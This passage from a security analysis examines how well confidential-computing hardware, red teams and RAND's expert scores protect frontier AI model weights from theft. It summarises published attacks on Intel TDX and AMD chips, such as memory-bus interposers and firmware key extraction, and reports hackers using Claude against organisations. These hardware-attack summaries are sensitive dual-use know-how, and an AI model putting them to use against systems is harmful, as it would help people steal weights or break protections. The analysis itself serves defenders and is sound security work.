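|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | AMD security processor | Several months | 19 | – | Physical attacks, repeated reading of ciphertext |
| Aktas and colleagues | TDX 1.0 | Nine months | 10 | 9.3 | Hardware attacks, MCHECK's code, SGX side of attestation |
| Hania and colleagues | TDX 1.5 | Four months | 6 | 7.9 | MCHECK, SGX side of attestation |
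| Swidowski and colleagues | TDX 1.5 | Five months | 5 | 7.9 | MCHECK's code, SGX side of attestation, memory access patterns |

The last column matters as much as the number of flaws. None of the three TDX teams reviewed the source code of MCHECK, an Intel program that checks whether the untrusted BIOS has configured the machine safely. Intel supplies MCHECK in encrypted form, and the security of everything the teams did review depends on it.

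The secrecy also affects what independent researchers publish. For *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) wanted to study how Intel and AMD check the routing of data inside their chips. They gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, and attacked AMD instead. The published attacks on AMD's start-up process are therefore weak evidence that Intel's is safer. A state that can recruit someone at Intel would not be stopped so early by the lack of public documentation.

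### Later attacks on parts the reviewers had examined

Both of Google's early reports conclude that the product meets "a high security bar". Researchers have since broken several of the parts those reports discuss.

The closest match concerns data routing on AMD chips. In 2022 Cohen and colleagues built a malicious PCIe device that posed as ordinary memory. When the security processor read a virtual machine's settings, the device could return a version with debugging turned on. AMD changed the firmware to check that the routing was locked and that every address it used belonged to real memory. In *Fabricked*, Schlüter and colleagues again diverted the security processor's memory traffic to a device. They found that the chip applies its routing rules for devices before those for memory, and that a malicious BIOS could change the device rules. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026)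 describes a similar attack from the hypervisor.

The resemblance suggests that the reviewers had found a weak area and that repairing one flaw there left others. *RMPocalypse* and Mior, two other attacks on AMD's start-up process, support this interpretation. The resemblance doesn't prove that AMD's 2022 fix was faulty, because its chips and firmware had changed since then.

A second case concerns something the reviewers had praised. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key, so that a thief who breaks into old firmware can't sign reports in the name of new firmware. The chip starts from a root secret and passes it repeatedly through a hash function, which is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse. In simplified form:

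*secret for version v = root secret hashed 255 − v times*

Version 10 receives the root secret hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Version 11 can hash its secret once more to get version 10's, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to get version 11's. Cohen and colleagues list this scheme among the features that help AMD recover from a vulnerability.

The scheme works only while the root secret stays hidden. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract it from a Milan processor, the generation Google had reviewed. They exploited a flaw, disclosed by AMD in 2021, in the security processor's permanent start-up code to load and run their own firmware. The chip stopped this firmware from reading the fuses that hold the secret but did not properly stop it from writing to fuses, which let them recover the secret indirectly.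 They could then forge a report for any firmware version. A model owner can therefore no longer exclude a dishonest operator with a Milan server by requiring a recent firmware version in the key-release policy.

In their review of Intel TDX, Aktas and colleagues anticipated parts of two later attacks. They considered what an attacker could do by corrupting encrypted memory at random, and named the debug setting as an easy target because the data around it tolerates damage. Three years later, DDRop switched on debugging in this way. Aktas and colleagues had judged error-correcting memory a sufficient defence, but they were considering Rowhammer, which flips bits by accessing neighbouring memory very often. An interposer is far more precise because its owner chooses which writes to block. Aktas and colleagues also reported that TDX offers no protection against physical replay.

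They also described several ways for a host to observe which memory a virtual machine uses, some precise to 64 bytes, and concluded that customers' software should defend itself. The 2025 review excluded such leaks from its scope. By April 2026, two months after Google published that review, Hornetz and colleagues, including Google researchers, had used leaks of this kind to read people's prompts. The earlier reviewers had identified the leak, but their general description gave customers little idea of how much it could reveal.

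Meta added a nonce to Private Processing after the Trail of Bits audit, but the nonce did not prevent a relay attack that a formal analysis later found.

On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed another group of vulnerabilities in the TDX module itself and rated the advisory high severity. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), they could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a customer's memory. Google had already updated its servers.

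### Estimating how many flaws remain

The number of flaws a review finds doesn't show how many it missed. Two successive reviews of TDX 1.5 found six and then five vulnerabilities, which could mean that few remained afterward or that each team found only a handful out of hundreds.

Two teams could do better by reviewing the same version separately and comparing their lists. If the teams are equally likely to find any flaw, a standard estimate is

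*total flaws = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both*

If one team finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10. Together they have found eight different flaws, so about two remain. If only one flaw appears on both lists, the estimated total rises to 30. They have found 10 of those, so about 20 remain.

Nobody can apply this formula to the real TDX reviews, because Google started only after Intel had fixed the flaws Microsoft found. The estimate would also tend to be too low, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other, and both would miss anything in MCHECK. Still, a manufacturer that wants to convince sceptical customers could learn more from two simultaneous reviews than from two in succession, although it would pay twice to find some of the flaws.

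### Red teams against whole organisations

The processor reviews assume that the attacker already controls the host. Red-team operations test how hard it is to gain that control and whether anyone notices.

In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an operation called SILENTSHIELD against an unnamed federal agency. According to CISA's July 2024 account, its team entered through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server and later used phishing to reach the Windows network. The team remained undetected for about five months. CISA had promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to fix it.

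CISA attributed the slow detection partly to poor log collection and to teams that didn't share information. The agency's defenders also relied on recognising known malicious tools and behaviour, so they missed methods new to them.

A CISA report from November 2024 describes a test team's simulated attack on a critical infrastructure organisation. The team got in through a web shell, a hidden page for controlling a server remotely, that an earlier security tester had left behind. The organisation's defenders noticed some of the team's early activity but did not act on it promptly. They relied too heavily on software that monitors individual computers and had too few protections on the network between them. Managers had also played down a vulnerability that their security staff had reported.

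Banks have the longest-running programmes. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, bases each attack on intelligence about the criminals and states likely to target that firm. Its published summaries, which don't name the firms, repeatedly describe weak passwords and access controls, poorly configured or unpatched systems, staff who fall for deception, and gaps in detection. The EU's TIBER scheme uses similar methods on live systems. Under the EU rules that now build on it, the active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and the firms covered generally repeat the test every three years.

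These operations targeted government, infrastructure and finance, so their results may not carry over to AI companies. But the weaknesses are general, and an intruder could use them to get around hardware confidentiality. Someone who takes over a company's Windows network can probably reach the accounts of the people who approve code or edit the key-release policy. A good objective for a red team at an AI company would therefore be to obtain a model key without triggering an alarm. The key could belong to a dummy model, so that success would expose nothing valuable. The team could be free to attack either the TEE or the people around it, and would almost certainly choose the people.

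Red teams also work under restrictions that a real adversary ignores. They can't lawfully threaten an employee's family, and few companies would let them offer staff real bribes. They are also small. A team of ten working for several months has roughly the resources of RAND's OC3, so a company that stops one has some evidence that it has reached SL3, but very little that it could stop the most capable states.

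### Rehearsing the decisions after a theft

A tabletop exercise usually takes a few hours and involves no hacking. A facilitator describes an emergency in stages, and the participants explain what they would do.

A rehearsal of a weight theft can show a company how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to shut down a server. The exercise might start at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, with an alert that a server running the company's best model has been sending out unusual amounts of encrypted data. Shutting it down would cut off paying customers, perhaps because of a false alarm, and the engineer on duty may lack the authority to do so. If it takes 90 minutes to reach someone who can approve the shutdown, a thief copying at one gigabit per second will already have a complete 400-gigabyte model.

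During an exercise, someone may propose revoking the model key. If this requires two people, one of them may be on a flight, and the participants may realise that one of them is also a suspect. Revoking the key also doesn't remove the weights from a server that has already decrypted them, so the company has to stop that server as well.

The facilitator can add that every attestation report still looks normal, since DDRop left its victim's attestation status unchanged. The participants then have to decide whether to distrust machines that pass every check. They may also have to act without knowing how the thief got in, as Microsoft did when someone stole its signing key. Someone must decide when to call the government and which agency to call, and find out what the company's lawyers will let them share.

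Governments also rehearse such incidents. CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with AI companies in June 2024, and published a playbook for sharing information about them in January 2025. A company that has already exchanged contact details with the right officials will lose less time during a real theft.

A tabletop exercise can't test whether the hardware works, because the facilitator decides what the attacker achieves. If the scenario assumes that the TEE protected the key, the exercise won't show whether an attacker could have extracted it. Participants may also describe what they ought to do rather than what they would do when tired and frightened. Companies can reduce this problem by making parts of the exercise real, for example by phoning the second key holder at night or shutting down a test server.

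### What it means when every attack fails

Suppose a red team attacks a protected system ten times and fails every time. If each attempt has the same unknown probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For *n* attempts it is

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Failed attempts | Highest success rate consistent with the result |
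|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if three attacks in a row fail, an attacker might still be able to break the system more than half the time. To lower the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's success rate to 5%, a company needs 59 failed attacks in a row. A bank that tests every three years would take about 175 years to run that many tests.

An adversary can also try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 26% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 95%. However many attempts the testers had, an adversary who gets the same number could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

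The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes that the adversary does what the testers did. A test that excludes bribery provides no bound on theft by bribery, and a determined adversary will look for whatever the test left out. Time limits also leave some of the risk untested. If three months of effort could succeed 26% of the time, two years of equally good effort could succeed 91% of the time, treating each three-month period as a separate attempt. Ten tests by one team are also not fully independent, because the team brings the same skills and blind spots each time.

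New techniques can quickly make a result worthless. In early October 2025, a team could have attacked a TDX server with DDR5 memory using the WireTap and Battering RAM methods, which worked only on DDR4. After 100 failed attempts, the formula would have put the success rate below 3%. Later that month, researchers published TEE.fail, which worked on such servers. The estimate would still have been correct for the older methods, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether the server was safe.

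### Repairs and faster detection

Supporters of threat exercises can reasonably reply that their purpose is to find problems while there is still time to fix them, and that nobody should use them to certify a system as safe. By that standard, the processor reviews did well. The four teams found 40 flaws, and Intel removed the ten in TDX 1.0 before releasing the production chips. Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five flaws they found against Google's customers.

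Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* argues that customers can take confidence from outsiders' help in strengthening TDX. That is fair for the flaws the outsiders found, but new features keep adding code that may contain more. Google's customers escaped the worst flaw of the 2025 review because Google had never switched on live migration. Swidowski and colleagues recommend letting operators turn off unused features for a whole machine and prove through attestation that they are off. This would protect customers even from undiscovered flaws in those features.

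A repair also takes time to reach customers. Intel supplied the corrected TDX software between September and December 2025, but it waited until after public disclosure in February 2026 to start the process that lets customers use attestation to check whether a machine has the update. Swidowski and colleagues explain that cloud providers needed months to test the software and customers needed time to change their policies. In the meantime, a customer could avoid the worst flaw by refusing to use any virtual machine whose attestation report showed that migration was allowed.

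Reviews should become cheaper as AI models do more of the searching. Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was particularly good at finding code vulnerable to one family of timing attacks. It also produced false alarms, partly because it had trouble with a threat model in which even the host is hostile. The TDX code was too long for it to read at once, and experts had to check every report. Models have improved a great deal since then, so repeating the review would probably find more flaws. Attackers have good models too, so it is more urgent both to repeat old reviews and to review new code. Google's researchers have already returned to AMD's products and found more flaws. AMD credits them with reporting a high-severity flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode and remove a confidential virtual machine's protection.

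The most useful result of a red-team exercise is often the time to detection. After SILENTSHIELD's covert phase, CISA's team worked with the agency's defenders to improve their monitoring. An AI company could use this time to set the limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes about 93 days, so an intruder who stays hidden for five months can finish. If better monitoring cuts the time to detection to 30 days, the intruder gets only about a third of the weights, or about two-thirds after compressing them to half their size.

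## Expert ratings of which attackers are stopped

Red teams cannot imitate the most capable states, so people mostly rely on expert opinion to judge defences against those states. RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024), which introduced the OC and SL scales, is the main collection of these opinions.

### How RAND produced its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had worked at such companies before. The rest were six national security officials, six prominent people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also used academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

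RAND used this material to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover. A method made the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. The last rule makes sense because states hide their best methods, but it means outsiders cannot verify a few of the entries.

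The experts then estimated how likely each of the five attacker classes was to succeed with each method. RAND showed them its provisional estimates, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where experts debated the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND also discarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

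Asking experts to comment on provisional scores was a reasonable use of busy people's time, but people who see a provisional number tend to stay close to it. An expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the subject, so a score for bribery or extortion could rest on the views of very few people.

### What the scores mean

A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. A 2 means 20 to 40%, a 3 means 40 to 60%, a 4 means 60 to 80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. These are some of RAND's scores:

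| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribe or recruit an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Get direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Penetrate physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
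| Use a side channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rows are the closest to hardware confidentiality, and they have the lowest scores. The experts gave a criminal syndicate a 60 to 80% chance of recruiting an insider, but no more than a 20% chance of defeating protected hardware. They gave even the most capable states only a 40 to 60% chance against the hardware. These scores support the argument that hardware protection is worth having, but also that a determined adversary will go around it.

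The rows are not strictly comparable. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus the specific defence the attack was meant to overcome. The hardware score is therefore for a company with protected hardware, while the bribery score is for one with hardly any protection against bribery. Vetting and two-person control should lower the bribery score.

RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Suppose a thief has to take over the host's software with a zero-day, reach the server and then defeat the hardware, which is roughly what the memory-bus attacks require. Taking the middle of each range and treating the steps as independent, the chance of completing all of them is

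*OC4: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 14%*

*OC5: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 32%*

These figures cover one attempt along one route, but a state can try again or use another route. The same calculation would be misleading for OC3, because RAND scored each class by its most capable member for the attack in question, and OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. There may be no single OC3 attacker who can both find a zero-day, as a gang might, and enter the building with a pass, as an employee might.

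### Where confidential computing appears

RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which security level. As a starting rule, it placed each defence at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for the attack that the defence prevents. Penetrating hardware and exploiting side channels both score 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, so defences against them start at SL4. RAND lists confidential computing at SL4, with the qualification "when available". SL5 includes it too, because each level builds on the ones below.

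A company can therefore reach SL3 without any confidential computing. RAND's SL3 measures mostly reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company runs an insider-threat programme. It also hires an elite outside red team and gives it access to the design and the code.

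To move from SL3 to SL4, a company needs more than confidential servers. RAND also asks for isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, heavier guarding, and hardware with audited source code.

The laboratory attacks of 2025 and 2026 raise doubts about the score of 1 that put hardware defences at SL4. An insider who can reach the rack and control the host could repeat an attack such as DDRop cheaply, and their chance of success now looks much higher than 20%. The score is meant to include the difficulty of gaining that access, so it might still be right for a gang working from outside. But if RAND raised the score to 2, its rule would move the corresponding defences down to SL3, and many more companies would have to guard against interposers.

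### How far to trust the scores

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what amateurs and criminals can do. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, recruiting insiders and what states can do, and especially about side channels. The ratings needed to judge whether hardware confidentiality can stop a state are therefore among those the experts disagreed about most.

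RAND gives several reasons to think the scores are too low. States probably have methods that none of the experts knew about. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse a tool it has already built at little cost, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack make the attack look harder than it is. The scores could also be too high, because people who spend their careers defending against spies may overrate them.

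It is hard to find out which error is larger because there is no public count of attempts to steal model weights, let alone one sorted by attacker, to check the ratings against. Companies could partly fill this gap by asking experts to predict the results of red-team exercises and then publishing how accurate the predictions were, but this would test the experts' judgement only about attackers that a red team can imitate.

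The scores are still useful for comparing routes and finding gaps. If a company has spent heavily on encrypted memory and nothing on vetting, the table gives it a good reason to reconsider. But the scores are not estimates of the probability that a particular company will lose its model.

### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Citing two people familiar with the matter, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

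Some accounts make the rating sound worse. The summary of Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below SL3, while the article itself reads "at or below". *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, and *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), from EconoTimes, both agree with Faisal, so the newspaper probably wrote "at or just below". The harsher version is closer to the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

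The distinction matters for criminals and insiders, whom a company at SL3 should probably be able to stop. It makes little difference for states, because even a company that fully meets SL3 has no good reason to expect to stop them.

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor can't see whether staff follow the approval rules or how quickly someone responds to an alarm. The rating could therefore be too high or too low.

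But according to Faisal, Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new chains of zero-days. It also said that no leading developer met that standard, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

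RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. A company that excludes sophisticated insiders is therefore not claiming to meet all of SL3, which fits a rating of "just below" quite well.

Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not confirm the newspaper's report. OpenAI has acknowledged the general problem in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. The company has also reportedly recruited from the CIA to defend itself against foreign spies (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

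Rosen thinks better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. Her case for a requirement is stronger if Rosen is right about the slowdown, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

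It is also unclear how strictly anyone can apply the levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. By July 2026 it was presenting an "SL3 Standard", according to a NIST workshop agenda (2026). Until assessors share a detailed standard and can inspect companies from the inside, two of them could reasonably disagree about whether a company is at SL3 or just below. RAND has also extended the method to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack vectors and a matching set of five levels, so the same uncertainty will probably affect more ratings.

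### Insiders at the cloud provider

Cloud companies run many of the servers that hold Anthropic's models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to security standards for each level of model capability. Critics have argued that Anthropic was breaking this policy because it could not stop insiders at the cloud companies.

The critics give the example of a senior executive at Amazon who decides to take a copy of Claude's weights. The executive has someone go to a server and either tamper with the hardware until it writes out the weights or read them from the memory bus. The critics say that no security expert they have spoken to believes an ordinary cloud datacentre could prevent this. They object that Anthropic promised protection it was not providing, though they do not necessarily think its defences are unreasonable.

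People who disagreed with the critics asked them to describe a more specific attack. As they understood it, the weights run inside a locked-down TEE, which receives keys only when it needs them, in a building designed to limit what insiders can do. They added that the same cloud companies run top-secret computing for the US government, so they presumably know how to control their staff. The critics replied that the top-secret facilities are separate, and that Claude appears to run in the ordinary ones.

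The later interposer attacks support the critics' view of the hardware. The defenders have a better case about people, because the executive would need help from technicians and whoever manages the host software, and any of them might refuse or report the attempt.

In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, and an executive who can send people into a datacentre and knows how its servers work would seem to be one. If the exclusion covers the staff of Anthropic's cloud providers as well as its own, the charge of a broken promise no longer applies to its current position, but the weights are as exposed as before. Anthropic could settle this by stating whether "sophisticated insiders" includes cloud staff. It could also state which of its models run on hardware that a provider's employees can physically reach.

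### Can weaker attackers now do what stronger ones could?

RAND scored the attacks as they stood in 2024 and marked seven of the 38 methods as ones that could change quickly, including social engineering, password cracking and several attacks on AI software. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, where AI may since have helped attackers most.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were testing OpenAI's security as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). A team of three falls between OC2, a lone professional, and OC3, a team of ten. OpenAI was a much harder target than the average company in RAND's scores.

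The break-in does not prove that such a team could steal a model, because getting into a company's systems is only one step towards the weights. Skilled people also broke into well-defended companies long before AI could help them. Better evidence would be how many similar teams tried and failed, and how long Hacktron would have needed without Claude.

Still, the direction is fairly clear. RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time, money, expertise and access, and AI can replace much of the people and time and some of the expertise. If it makes a lone professional as good at finding zero-days as a criminal syndicate was in 2024, the professional's score rises from 2 to 4, and the chance of success from 20–40% to 60–80%. AI helps much less with bribery and physical access, where lone professionals score 1, because a better model doesn't give them the money or courage those attacks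 require.

States also gain from AI. *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against more than 30 organisations, with AI carrying out up to 90% of the attack. The hackers already had state backing, and AI let them attack more targets with less work. RAND's scores are for a single operation, so they do not reflect the extra attempts that AI allows.

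Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can help companies find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models. How long the window lasts depends partly on how quickly companies install the fixes, which has often taken months for processor flaws.

If more attackers can take over a server's host software, a TEE that keeps the weights secret from that software is more useful than it was in 2024. But attackers can also use AI to search for flaws in the firmware and microcode that protect the TEE, as Google's reviewers did with Intel's TDX code. Interposer attacks have changed least, because someone still needs physical access to the server. A company using RAND's table today should rescore the software attacks first, especially for the weaker classes of attacker. It should not assume that an attacker who has moved up a class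 in hacking has also moved up in bribery or burglary.
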